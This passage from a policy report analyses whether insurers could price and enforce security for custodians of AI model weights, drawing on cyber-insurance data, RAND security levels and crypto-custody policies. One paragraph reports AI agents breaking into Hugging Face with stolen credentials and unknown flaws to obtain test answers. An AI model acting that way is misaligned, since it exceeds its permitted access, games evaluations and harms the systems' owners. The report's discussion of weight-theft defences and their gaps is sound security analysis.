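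Competition had more effect on retentions. NAIC reports that many companies used the softer market of 2024 to seek higher limits and lower retentions. So insurers may have kept their security conditions but weakened the financial incentive that a high retention gives customers to avoid losses.

The survival of the multi-factor authentication requirement is also a weak test. By 2024 most companies that bought cyber insurance had probably adopted it, so an insurer lost few sales by continuing to ask for it. A better test would be whether an insurer could introduce a new, expensive condition while its competitors were cutting prices.

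Insurers can also enforce a condition by refusing a claim, and some policies exclude losses that result from failing to maintain adequate security. Of about 38,500 cyber claims that American insurers closed in 2024, roughly three-quarters ended without a payment. According to the law firm alert, insurers attribute many of these to poor controls, false applications and late notice. But 38% of the unpaid claims were on excess policies, which pay only after a loss has used up another policy. Companies often notify all their insurers in case a loss grows, and some report incidents that turn out to cost less than their retention. The total therefore doesn't show how many companies went unpaid because they had broken a security condition.

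### Predicting claims, demanding controls and causing adoption

People who say that cyber insurance works often combine three separate ideas: that companies with a certain control file fewer insurance claims, that insurers demand the control, and that companies would not have adopted it without insurance. There is good evidence that insurers demand certain controls, but it doesn't establish the other two ideas.

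Insurers and brokers can study what predicts claims by comparing what they know about customers with the claims those customers later make. Marsh McLennan's Cyber Risk Intelligence Center did this with Searchlight Cyber, a company that monitors the parts of the internet where criminals trade. According to NAIC, they found that organisations with any data or mention on the dark web were more likely to suffer an attack and make a claim than organisations with none, and the association was statistically significant. Marsh sells insurance and Searchlight sells the monitoring, so both would benefit if companies acted on the result.

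An insurer could use this finding to set prices without knowing why it holds. But a company wouldn't necessarily reduce its risk by getting a mention removed. The mention might be there because a criminal had already stolen one of the company's passwords.

A control can predict fewer claims even if it does nothing. Suppose that half of 1,000 companies have good security teams and a 2% annual chance of a claim, while the other half don't and have an 8% chance. Multi-factor authentication has no effect, but 450 of the companies with good teams use it and only 100 of the others do. The 550 companies that use it would make 17 claims a year on average, a rate of 3.1%. The 450 that don't would make 33, a rate of 7.3%. Comparing only these two rates would suggest that the control more than halved the risk.

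Multi-factor authentication does stop some attacks, since a thief with only a password can't log in. But its measured benefit could be too large if the companies that chose to install it were also more careful in other ways. An insurer that made careless companies install it might then see less benefit than the measurements suggest.

Showing that insurance caused adoption is harder still. Companies had other reasons to improve their logins after 2020. They had read about ransomware, many more of their staff were working from home, and the US government had ordered its own agencies to use multi-factor authentication. Some would have adopted it without an insurer. NAIC's statement about improved hygiene includes no comparison with uninsured companies that faced the same attacks.

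Insurers could provide a better test from their own records. They usually introduce a new security requirement when a policy comes up for renewal, so a company that renews in January faces it six months before a similar company that renews in July. If the January group adopted the required control first, insurance probably caused the adoption. If that group then had fewer break-ins during those six months, the control probably worked. Researchers would need reports of break-ins that didn't depend on the policy terms, because a new retention could also change what companies reported.

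Researchers can at least learn from interviews why a board approved the spending. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan used interviews to study whether cyber insurance could encourage better security, and emphasised its shortcomings.

### Trends in claims

Published claims data show no consistent trend. American insurers received about 7.7 claims per 1,000 policies in 2023, 10.7 in 2024 and 9.6 in 2025, calculated from totals reported by NAIC and Hinton. These averages are a poor guide to large companies, because more than half of all policies in 2024 were cheap additions to other insurance, and together those additions brought in 4% of premiums.

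Large customers of Chubb, one of the largest cyber insurers, made about 15 claims per 100 policies in 2024 and about 10 in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb: Cyber Claim Severity Nearly Doubled for Large Businesses* (2026). But the average claim nearly doubled in size, so the cost per policy probably rose by at least a quarter. Among medium-sized customers, claims fell from about 6 to just over 5 per 100 policies while the average cost of a claim rose from $619,000 to $759,000, so the cost per policy stayed roughly the same.

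One explanation is that basic defences stop the easier attacks and leave the serious ones. Another is that criminals now choose their targets more carefully. Chubb doesn't give the same figures for uninsured companies, and its mix of customers may also have changed.

### Compliance and breach reports

Many cyber insurers include advice and services with their policies, such as staff training, template security plans and a lawyer to call after a break-in. These help a company follow privacy law and show a court that it took its duties seriously, but they may do little to keep intruders out. A company with a response plan and trained staff looks responsible after a theft, even if it had not fixed the server the thief came in through.

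The same concern with appearances affects what insurers learn after a break-in. In the United States, someone suing a company can usually demand its relevant documents. The law gives some protection to communications with lawyers and documents prepared for a lawsuit, but much less to reports a company would have written anyway to run its business. So a lawyer hires the forensic investigators, which makes it easier to argue that their work was preparation for a lawsuit. The lawyer may also prefer that they write down as little as possible, because a document that says an administrator's account had no second login check could help the other side prove negligence.

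This helps explain the gaps that Schwarcz and Wolff describe in insurers' claims files, even where the insurer supplied the lawyer. Leaving the safeguards unrecorded can make sense for a single claim, because it may reduce the damages the insurer has to pay, but over many claims it prevents the insurer from learning which controls work.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, half of which monitor data leaving their networks. Thieves steal data from 20 of them, 5 with monitoring and 15 without. If monitoring made no difference, 5 or fewer of the 20 would have had it only about 2% of the time, so the insurer could reasonably conclude that monitoring helps. Now suppose the insurer's files record whether the company had monitoring for only 8 of the 20 thefts, 2 with it and 6 without. The proportions are the same, but 2 or fewer of the 8 would have had monitoring about 14% of the time by chance,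 so the insurer can't be nearly as confident.

The missing records probably aren't random either, since a lawyer has the most reason to leave out that a company lacked a safeguard. Suppose 5 thefts were from companies with monitoring and 15 were from companies without it. If the files record the monitoring in all 5 cases but its absence in only 3 of the 15, the insurer might conclude that monitoring makes theft more likely.

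Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers of AI agents encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims, and that insurers share a database of incidents. A report with standard questions would fill the gaps in the files. But unless the law protected the report, a policyholder might have to choose between getting its claim paid and creating evidence against itself. Legislators could protect the report while still letting victims get the facts from witnesses and computer records.

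### Ransoms

Insurance can also change how criminals behave towards insured victims, which economists call third-party moral hazard. Trout includes it among the factors that determine how well insurers regulate. The dispute over ransoms is about whether insurers' money has encouraged more attacks.

One argument that cyber insurance has made ransomware worse is that it encourages ransom payments. An insured company that can't restore its files might prefer to pay, because the insurer bears most of the cost. The insurer may agree if a $1 million ransom would avoid $4 million of lost business and repairs, saving it $3 million on the claim. The ransom then funds attacks on other companies, most of which have a different insurer or none, so the insurer that paid doesn't bear most of the harm.

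Suppose a quarter of uninsured victims pay a ransom, averaging $1 million. A criminal can then expect $250,000 from each attack. If insurance raised the share who paid to half, he could expect $500,000, and some unprofitable attacks would become profitable. He might also search the victim's network for the insurance policy before setting the ransom.

However, insurers often bring in professional negotiators. NAIC repeats a figure from the security company Arctic Wolf that negotiators can cut payments by 64%. If they did so in every case in the example, the criminal could expect only $180,000 from each attack, less than if nobody had insurance. Arctic Wolf sells help to victims of attacks, and we can't tell from its figure how much the same victims would have paid without a negotiator. Insurance could make ransomware more or less profitable, depending on how many more victims pay and how much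 less each one pays.

Ransomware victims have recently paid less often. The research company Chainalysis estimates that only 28% made a traceable payment in 2025, a record low, as the law firm alert reports. It attributes the fall to police action, better preparation by companies and a growing reluctance to pay. Insurers may have contributed to the better preparation by demanding backups, and limits on ransomware cover also leave companies with more of their own money at risk. But insurers are only one of several possible causes. An insurance company also paid the largest ransom known to NAIC by 2022, just under $40 million, after criminals attacked its own systems.

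A company with good backups can refuse to pay for the return of its encrypted files, but backups wouldn't help against a thief who threatens to publish stolen weights, because the thief would still have a copy. If insurers became known for paying to keep weights off the internet, criminals who had no use for a model would have a reason to steal one. Insurers could avoid this by refusing to cover payments for a thief's promise to delete the weights. That would be easier to defend than refusing to pay for the return of a hospital's files.

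### Large custodians and attacks by states

Insurers' ability to impose basic conditions is the effect most likely to carry over to custodians of weights. It would matter most for smaller hosts, such as the invented Larkfield from earlier sections, which may resemble the companies that cyber insurers already cover. In the last section's example, a thief took the weights with an administrator's stolen password. A hardware key would probably have stopped him, even if he worked for a government, because state hackers also use stolen passwords when they can. Underwriters who already ask companies about their suppliers could extend the same questions to everyone with access to the weights.

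Amazon, Google or a leading AI developer would gain much less. These companies invented some of the controls that insurers now demand, and they employ more security engineers than most insurers. An insurer's records of thousands of ransomware attacks on small businesses wouldn't help them much against a spy who joins the staff.

There is also less evidence about companies of this kind. AM Best found that large companies with sophisticated security were moving their cyber risk into captives, according to *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* (2026). The captives' results don't appear in NAIC's figures, so public data increasingly omit the custodians that matter most.

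Some of what insurers achieved against ransomware doesn't help against theft. Good backups reduce claims by letting a company recover without paying a ransom, but they don't stop a thief from copying a file. The cyber insurer Resilience saw more attacks in late 2025 that only stole data, and called for companies to focus more on prevention than on recovery. A model custodian's insurer would need to have that focus from the start.

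Insurers can also learn less from espionage than from ransomware. Ransomware criminals reveal themselves because they want to be paid, whereas a government that has copied a model would prefer that nobody found out. An insurer could go years without a claim and conclude that its conditions were working. Lawyers' reluctance to record what went wrong would do more damage here than in ordinary cyber insurance, because an insurer that sees one theft in a decade has no other reports to make up for a missing one.

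Third-party moral hazard should be weaker where the thief is a state. An intelligence agency that wants a model to use or study gains nothing from the custodian's insurance, so cover wouldn't attract it the way an insured ransom might attract a criminal.

Standard conditions could even harm a model divided among several hosts. If one insurer, or several with the same checklist, recommended the same login service and monitoring software to all three hosts in a two-of-three scheme, each host might become harder to break into, but all three would share any flaw in those products. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at companies around the world, with no attacker involved. The insurer of a divided model would need to accept different products at different hosts, even if it thought one product was the best.

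## What an insurer could require of a custodian and how it could check

An insurer has to state its requirements for protecting model weights in terms that it and the custodian will read the same way after a theft. If the insurer of Larkfield, the invented host from earlier sections, requires "appropriate access controls", Larkfield can argue after any theft that it had them. The insurer could instead require a hardware key for every account that can read the weights, which an engineer can check in an afternoon.

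### RAND's levels as insurance terms

RAND's five security levels are the obvious source for an insurer's terms, since developers already refer to them. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
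| SL2 | Most professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Hardware keys for sensitive access, weights kept only on servers, tracking of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but not easily copy them, approval by several people, attack tests by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, four independent layers of security |
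| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

An underwriter can't simply require "SL3" in a policy. RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The experts it consulted broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If an insurer refused a claim because Larkfield's defences fell short of SL4, each side could find a respected expert to support it.

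Adding up credits for good features, a common way for insurers to price a risk, works badly for model custody. RAND warns that extra investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. A host with excellent staff vetting is still a high risk if it has forgotten a copy of the weights on a weak server, because a thief will target that server.

An underwriter needs something to inspect, and developers' own promises don't provide it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one developer's commitment to security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", which the developer says refers to RAND's goals and principles rather than the listed measures. RAND intended its work to allow that flexibility.

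Since 2024, several groups have tried to make the security of model weights easier to audit. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* assigns codes to individual controls. For example, MW.SSI-1 means storing weights on secure servers, and MW.CPMW-1 means encrypting them in storage and in transit. An insurance policy could cite these codes, but it would still have to define "secure server".

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. It renamed the project in October 2026, after a presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026, but no finished set of controls. NIST plans a set for developers that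 could eventually give insurers a common checklist.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to set requirements for the top security level. It proposes additions to the NIST catalogue, drafted with help from security staff at leading developers. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff programmes. An inspector could check many of them, including interlocking doors at every entrance, a ban on wireless devices, and encryption equipment from two different suppliers on each link between sites.

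But under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the site. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this gives meaningful assurance. An underwriter should give very little credit for a certificate the applicant signed itself. An insurer that demanded SL5 today would probably have no customers anyway, because current best practice at AI developers does not reach it, as the Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

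RAND has also extended its scale to the techniques used to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) identifies 44 ways that knowledge of these techniques could leak, including casual conversations. A log can record who opened a weights file but not what an engineer told a friend at a conference. An insurer would be wise to treat weights and techniques as separate assets and cover only the weights, because it can check access to them.

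### A specimen schedule

The schedule below illustrates what Larkfield's insurer might ask for and is not any insurer's wording. The conditions are protections a competent host could have in place within months. The discounts are for protections that cost more or depend on newer equipment.

| Protection | Role in the policy | Evidence | What the evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of every copy of the weights and every key that unlocks them | Condition | The inventory, compared with a search of storage and transfer records | A copy that someone has altered or already taken away |
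| Encrypted storage, with the keys on separate equipment | Condition | Settings read directly from the machines | Misuse by someone with permission to use the keys |
| Hardware keys for administrators, and two people to approve any export | Condition | A list of accounts, and an attempt by one person to export a file | Two people who collude |
| Access logs that administrators can't edit | Condition | A test access by the assessor, which must appear in the log | Access by a route that creates no log entry |
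| Yearly attack test by an outside team | Condition, with a discount for good results | The team's instructions, findings and list of repairs | Anything the team could not try |
| Staff vetting | Condition for basic checks, discount for deeper ones | Dated records for everyone with access | Someone whom a thief recruits later |
| Hardware attestation | Discount | Signed reports from the chips | Flaws in approved software, and physical attacks |
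| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Discount | An attempt to send out a large dummy file | Slow theft, or removal of a disk |

Suppose attestation and the limit on outgoing data together cut the annual chance of theft from 5% to 3%. With $50 million at stake, the insurer's expected cost would fall by $1 million, and it could lower Larkfield's $3 million premium by up to that amount. The 3% would be an engineer's estimate. American property insurers similarly use a score from 0 to 105.5 for how well each community can fight fires, as Trout and colleagues describe, but they can compare the scores with many years of fires.

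An assessor can check the inventory by calculating a fingerprint of the weights file, a short number derived from its contents, and searching Larkfield's storage for files with the same fingerprint. Changing a single bit changes the fingerprint, so a compressed copy or one saved in another format won't match. The assessor therefore also needs to look for large files and transfers that nobody can explain.

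Hardware attestation lets a chip prove what software it is running. The manufacturer places a secret signing key inside the chip. When the chip starts, it calculates fingerprints of the software it loads. The assessor sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprints, so Larkfield can't pass off an old report as a new one. The assessor then checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list.

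Attestation shows that a genuine chip started with approved software, but not that the software is free of flaws or that no other machine holds a copy of the model. Thiergart and colleagues add that commercial security claims for AI chips exclude physical attacks, and that a thief might combine several permitted operations to get data out.

The limit on outgoing data works because weights are much larger than answers. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes, and a machine sends its users 100,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, or 3.2 million bits a second. If the machine's output were capped at that rate, a thief would need about 58 days to send out the weights, compared with less than half an hour over a 10-gigabit link. The limit gives Larkfield's staff time to notice the theft if they are watching for it. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits, which some thought extremely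 useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

The value of an attack test depends on what the testers are allowed to try. For SL3, RAND recommends a well-funded team that can see the system's design and code and that also tests insider threats. A host could pass a cheap test run over the internet even if one of its engineers can copy the weights.

Vetting is the hardest protection to judge, because the insurer can confirm that Larkfield did the checks but not that the employee is loyal. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of vetting, from baseline checks to interviews with the employee and referees. They doubt that a private company can vet staff well enough against a hostile state without the government's help, and note that laws in California and Illinois may restrict monitoring.

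### Three certificates for three hosts

If the developer divides its weights among three hosts in a two-of-three scheme, each host could meet the whole schedule and be certified. The 0.7% chance of theft in the first section's example assumed that breaches at the hosts were independent. If every breach came from a weakness that all three hosts shared, the chance would be 5%, and dividing the weights would not have reduced the risk. The certificates would be the same in both cases because each assessor examined only one host, so somebody has to compare the hosts with each other to check that they are independent.

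| What must be separate | Evidence | A link that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Registers of owners, and signed statements about major lenders and investors | An investor behind a shell company |
| Administrators | One assessor's comparison of all staff and contractors with access | A contractor that serves two hosts under different names |
| Software | Full lists of components, including login services, update services and chip firmware | A company that supplies two of the hosts' suppliers |
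| Jurisdictions | Each host's parent company, and the location of its machines and staff | A government order to a foreign parent company |

Putting the hosts in different countries may not be enough. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to American law may have to hand over data it stores abroad. Hosts in Germany and Japan could both receive orders from American authorities if American companies owned them.

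Few companies make AI chips, so an insurer will rarely find three hosts with nothing in common. It might accept a shared chip maker and charge for the risk, but refuse to cover hosts that share a login service, because they could replace it. It would also need to inspect the machine on which the developer divided the weights and any machine that puts them back together, since each holds the complete file.

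In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI identified as North Korean stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit by exploiting a link between supposedly separate key holders. Several people, each with a separate key, had to approve a transfer from the account, but they all relied on the same outside company's software to show them what they were approving. The hackers had altered that software. An assessor who checked only the keys could have certified every one as secure and missed the shared software.

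### Questionnaire, certificate, inspection and monitoring

Suppose, on a random day of the year, a Larkfield engineer creates an emergency account without a hardware key and forgets to remove it. An underwriter who sends a questionnaire once a year would learn of the account about six months later on average, if Larkfield answers correctly. Trout and colleagues say policyholders often answer incorrectly, through misunderstanding or deliberate misrepresentation. An inspector who comes every quarter would find the account after about six weeks on average, and software that checks the accounts every day would find it within a day.

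A certificate adds the judgment of a trained outsider, but it can go out of date as easily as a questionnaire. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which grades audits of AI developers by how much assurance they give, suggests that certificates should become invalid automatically when something important changes. Its lowest grade is a review that typically lasts a few weeks. Some professions would not call that an audit, though it still gives better evidence than a company's self-assessment.

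Cyber insurers' automated scans are cheap and frequent, but they cover only what is visible from the internet. The machines that hold Larkfield's weights should not be visible from there, so a scan would reveal more about Larkfield's website than about the security of those machines. Trout and colleagues want insurers to work with cloud companies, which can see how their customers have set up their security. This would help less with Larkfield, because the cloud company would be reporting on its own security.

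An insurer that relies on a custodian's own records needs a way to detect changes to them. The highest grade in *Frontier AI Auditing* includes logs that reveal tampering. In a simple version, each log entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, and Larkfield sends the latest fingerprint to its insurer every hour. If an administrator later deletes one of those entries, the log no longer matches the fingerprint the insurer holds. This method can't reveal an access that an administrator stopped the system from recording.

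Continuous monitoring also needs a way to send information out of the building, which a thief might use too. The draft SL5 standard allows the most sensitive network no outside connection, so an insurer would have to send an inspector or accept reports on physical media. For a host like Larkfield, a reasonable compromise would be an inspection before cover starts, daily automatic checks of a few facts such as the list of accounts, and a yearly attack test. The questionnaire would help the inspector decide where to look.

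### What AIUC-1 tests

To be certified under AIUC-1, the standard published by the insurance start-up AIUC, a company's AI agent has to reach set scores in tests that outsiders repeat every quarter. Weight security has no equivalent tests. The AIUC-1 tests include more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. They show how the agent behaves when someone tries to trick it, whereas a questionnaire would only cover whether it has safeguards.

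Some of the standard's controls sound relevant to theft. LatticeFlow AI lists one that aims to stop AI systems from leaking a company's intellectual property, which concerns what an agent reveals in its output. According to Open Cybersecurity, an unofficial guide, another control protects the deployed model with minimal software, vulnerability scans and integrity checks. The integrity checks wouldn't detect a thief copying the weights, because copying doesn't change them.

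Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for AIUC, state that the AIUC-1 standard has no controls for the cloud companies and model developers an agent depends on. These companies are the main custodians of the weights. If a law firm rents a model that runs at Larkfield, an underwriter who sees the AIUC-1 certificate for the firm's agent learns almost nothing about who can read the weights.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a rival to AIUC-1, is more relevant to custody because it concentrates on cybersecurity across the AI supply chain. The Alliance publishes guidance for auditing model developers against the matrix, but the guidance sets no minimum test scores and relies on auditors' professional judgment, so AIUC-1's method is better for an insurer. A custody standard would need regular tests in which somebody tries to take the weights.

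### When an answer is untrue

An insurer that relies on a customer's statement can still sue if the statement turns out to be false. In 2022 Travelers, an American insurer, sold a cyber policy to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. According to Travelers' complaint, filed in federal court that July, the manufacturer's chief executive had signed a statement that the company used multi-factor authentication for remote access and administrators' accounts. After a ransomware attack in May, Travelers found that the company used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed in August to cancel the policy from the start, so no judge decided whether the statement was a lie or a mistake.

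Lawyers call this rescission. The insurer normally returns the premium and owes nothing on any claim. If Larkfield had made a false statement about its hardware keys, its insurer could return $3 million and avoid paying $50 million. Rescission should make Larkfield answer carefully, but it also gives the insurer less reason to check the answer before a theft, because the insurer may be able to avoid paying the claim afterwards.

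The developer would suffer too, because it would still have a claim against Larkfield for the stolen weights, but no insurer would cover Larkfield's liability. A developer that relies on its host's insurance should therefore want the insurer to inspect first and give up some of its right to rescind. Laws on compulsory car insurance often protect accident victims by limiting the insurer's right to rescind.

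English law treats honest mistakes less drastically. Under the Insurance Act 2015, if the insurer would still have sold the policy but at a higher price, it can reduce the payout in proportion. If Larkfield paid $3 million for cover that should have cost $4 million, the insurer would pay three-quarters of the $50 million, or $37.5 million. Larkfield would still lose $12.5 million through its mistake, but the developer would have a much better chance of being paid.

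Rescission deals only with what was untrue when the policy began. If every administrator had a hardware key in January and Larkfield created the emergency account in June, its application was accurate. The insurer therefore needs a condition that applies throughout the year and states clearly what happens if Larkfield breaks it. Under English law, the insurer generally can't rely on a breach that could not have made the loss more likely, so it couldn't refuse a claim for a stolen disk because of a missing hardware key.

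### Insurance for cryptocurrency keys

Insurers already cover cryptocurrency custodians, whose main job is to protect secret numbers called private keys. Anyone with the key to an account can transfer the coins in it. Custodians keep some keys "hot", on connected machines that can make payments quickly, and others "cold", on offline equipment, often in a vault.

The insurance a cryptocurrency custodian can buy depends on how it stores its keys. Crime policies may cover hot keys, which are kept online, while specie policies, developed for valuables such as gold and art, mostly cover cold keys, which are kept offline. A specie underwriter wants to know how the custodian creates keys, where it keeps backups and who can enter the vault, and may send someone to check. Custodians can also have an auditor check them against the CryptoCurrency Security Standard, which includes rules for creating,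 storing and replacing keys. Model weights in a vault are like cold keys, but they have to be loaded on a working machine for the model to answer anyone, and then they are more like hot keys.

Crypto custodians could buy substantial insurance, but for much less than the value of the assets they held. In 2019 the exchange Coinbase announced a $255 million limit for its hot keys, which it said controlled less than 2% of its customers' coins. Another custodian, BitGo, announced $100 million of cover through Lloyd's the same year and later raised it to $250 million. In 2020 the exchange Gemini used its own captive to bring its cover for offline storage to $200 million, more than it could buy from outside insurers.

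BitGo's insurance covers the copying of keys and theft by BitGo's employees, and a custodian of model weights would want cover for both. But the policy applies only where BitGo holds all the keys. Many customers keep one or more keys themselves so that BitGo can't move the coins alone, and the policy doesn't cover their accounts. The insurers have therefore covered a single custodian whose whole system they could examine, and avoided the arrangement that most resembles secret-shared weights.

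Exclusions also limit what these policies cover. Coinbase's cover does not apply when a thief gets into one customer's account with that customer's password. In December 2014 a thief used a hacked email account to trick executives at BitPay, a payments company, into sending him 5,000 bitcoins, worth about $1.8 million. BitPay's insurer refused the claim, arguing that the policy covered computer fraud that directly moved property out of the company's premises, but BitPay's own executives had sent the coins. BitPay sued. Public records of insurers paying large claims are harder to find, so the existence of these policies is better evidence that underwriters will inspect a custodian than that they will pay.

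The comparison fails when it comes to detecting theft. A thief who copies a key profits by moving the coins, and the transfer appears on a public ledger. The custodian notices the loss, and its insurer learns that a control has failed. A theft of weights may leave no such sign, so Larkfield's insurer may never find out that a control failed.

A cryptocurrency custodian that suspects someone has copied a key can move the coins to a new account, which makes the copy worthless. Larkfield can't make a stolen copy of the complete weights worthless, but if a thief has only one share, the developer can issue new shares before the thief gets a second. An insurer of divided weights should therefore require the hosts to report any suspected loss of a share at once, and the developer to replace all the shares within days.

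### The inspectors and their files

Few people can judge whether a custodian would withstand an attack by a state. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its report, many of them from governments and AI developers, and even they disagreed about the higher security levels. An insurer would have to compete with its own customers to hire such people, and a $3 million premium from one policy wouldn't pay for a team.

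The insurer could hire outside assessors instead. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommended that institutions use qualified external assessors when they lack the competence, independence or access to do an assessment themselves. AIUC would gain business from this, but the principle suits insurers as well as banks. Several insurers could share one assessor, but anything the assessor missed would then affect all of them.

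An inspection also creates information useful to a thief. If a broker sends Larkfield's application to five insurers and each consults two different reinsurers, fifteen companies besides the broker will hold a description of Larkfield's defences. Insurers are themselves vulnerable, and criminals extracted nearly $40 million from one of them. Trout and colleagues suggest lower premiums for applicants that give evaluators deeper access, but accept that this access creates security risks. For a custodian of weights, those risks could outweigh the discount.

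Larkfield could keep the detailed report on its own premises and let the underwriter read it there. The insurers and reinsurers would receive only a list of which conditions Larkfield met, which it failed and when it would fix the failures. If the weights were divided among three hosts, a single assessor could compare the hosts' suppliers and staff and tell each host only which links it had to remove. The assessor would then know more about the model's protection than anyone else, so it would also need vetting. Under the draft SL5 standard, an inspector without the highest clearance could enter the most sensitive areas only with an escort.

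### Audits that the law requires

An audit that the law already requires could save an insurer some of this work. Two sets of California rules that took effect in January 2026 could help. One of them, S.B. 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights, and forbids them to make materially false statements about whether they follow it. An underwriter can compare the framework with the developer's insurance application. But the developer writes the framework, and if it promises only to pursue RAND's goals, its compliance proves little about how secure the weights are.

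California's new privacy regulations require many large businesses to have cybersecurity audits, with the first reports due in 2028. The auditors will look at authentication, encryption, access, logs and attack tests, which make up much of the specimen schedule. But the audits are meant to protect personal information, so an auditor could do the job properly without examining the system that holds the weights. The business can also use an internal auditor, and it sends the state a certification instead of the full report.

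An audit under Illinois SB 315 would be more useful to an insurer the more it examined beyond the developer's paperwork. An auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its own safety framework may give the developer a clean report without anyone trying to copy the weights. The insurer would want to know whether the auditor tested the controls, which sites the audit covered, and when it took place. It would also need the full report, because a public summary should omit the details most useful to a thief, which are also the ones the insurer most needs.

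The insurer could make disclosure of the report a condition of cover. Checking the hosts is harder, because a law that applies to developers may not give an auditor the right to enter Larkfield, and one developer's auditor has no reason to ask whether three hosts share a contractor. The developer could write into its hosting contracts the right to inspect each host's site and to ask about its contractors, and the insurer could refuse cover until it did.

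## Whether the risk can be priced with almost no claims

An insurer that has inspected Larkfield, the invented host from earlier sections, still has to estimate the chance that someone will steal the weights. The earlier examples used an invented figure of 5% a year. Leung and colleagues list six conditions that make a risk insurable. One is that the insurer can assess how likely a loss is and how large it would be. Insurers usually base this assessment on past claims, but there are almost none for stolen weights.

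### The public record of thefts

As of October 2026, no developer or government seems to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights. Several incidents come close, but they differ in what got out and how, so an underwriter who counted them together would get a misleading rate.

The best-known leaks of model weights came from people who had permission to hold them. In February 2023 Meta began giving its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer posted a compressed copy of a model that the customer had received early. The chance of such a leak depends mainly on how many outsiders receive the weights, so an underwriter should ask the developer for a list of recipients.

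Early in 2023, someone got into an internal OpenAI forum and stole details of how the company designed its technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not disclose the breach publicly, and the press reported it only the next year. An insurer relying on news reports would not have known about it until then.

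A competitor can also copy some of what a model does through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. In September 2026 three American security agencies warned that six Chinese AI companies had done this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports. Better protection of the weights file wouldn't have prevented the copying. Distillation may make theft of the weights less likely, because a company that can get much of a model's ability by asking it questions has less reason to risk stealing them.

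The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify, because the company stores models for others. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to reach its production database, but they were looking for the answers to a test. Hugging Face warned that the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. For an insurer of model custody, this is a near miss, because the agents got deep into a custodian's systems but were not after the models.

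### What fifty years without a theft would show

Suppose ten similar custodians have each held weights for five years, a total of 50 custodian-years, and none has discovered a theft. If the true rate were 6% a year, the chance of seeing no theft would be about 5%. Statisticians therefore call 6% the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of custodian-years gives approximately this figure. The bound is the highest rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible, and lower rates fit the record better.

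A statistician can get a single best estimate by starting with a prior, a set of beliefs about the theft rate before seeing the record, and updating it. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice when little is known beforehand, in effect adds half a theft to the count. With no thefts in 50 years, that gives an estimate of 1% a year. Another common prior, which treats every rate as equally likely at the start, adds a whole theft and gives 2%.

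The table shows what these rates would cost an insurer that offered a $500 million limit, if every theft eventually led to a claim for the full limit.

| Method | All thefts discovered | One theft in four discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 1%, or $5 million a year | 4%, or $20 million a year |
| Every rate equally likely at first | 2%, or $10 million a year | 8%, or $40 million a year |
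| 95% upper bound | 6%, or $30 million a year | 24%, or $120 million a year |

The insurer can't tell from the record which row to use. A single theft would also triple the Jeffreys estimate, from 1% to 3%.

The last column is higher because watching 50 custodian-years and noticing only a quarter of the thefts gives no more information than watching 12.5 custodian-years and noticing them all. Nobody knows the real fraction, and it may be lower than a quarter because spies hide their thefts.

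An insurer pays only for thefts that somebody discovers. If 4% of its customers had their weights stolen each year and a quarter of those thefts were discovered, it would receive claims from 1% of customers a year. A price based on that 1% would cover the claims, even though the true theft rate was four times as high. New monitoring that raised the share of thefts discovered from a quarter to three-quarters, but stopped none of them, would raise expected claims from $5 million to $15 million a year. The insurer should therefore want monitoring that catches a thief during the copying, but it has a financial reason not to ask for monitoring that reveals the theft a month later.

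The 50 years also have to resemble the year ahead. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, and they expect claims data on AI agents to lag behind the risk. Thieves can use these agents too, so a custodian's year without a theft in 2023 is weak evidence of its risk in 2027.

### Why claims can't show which controls work

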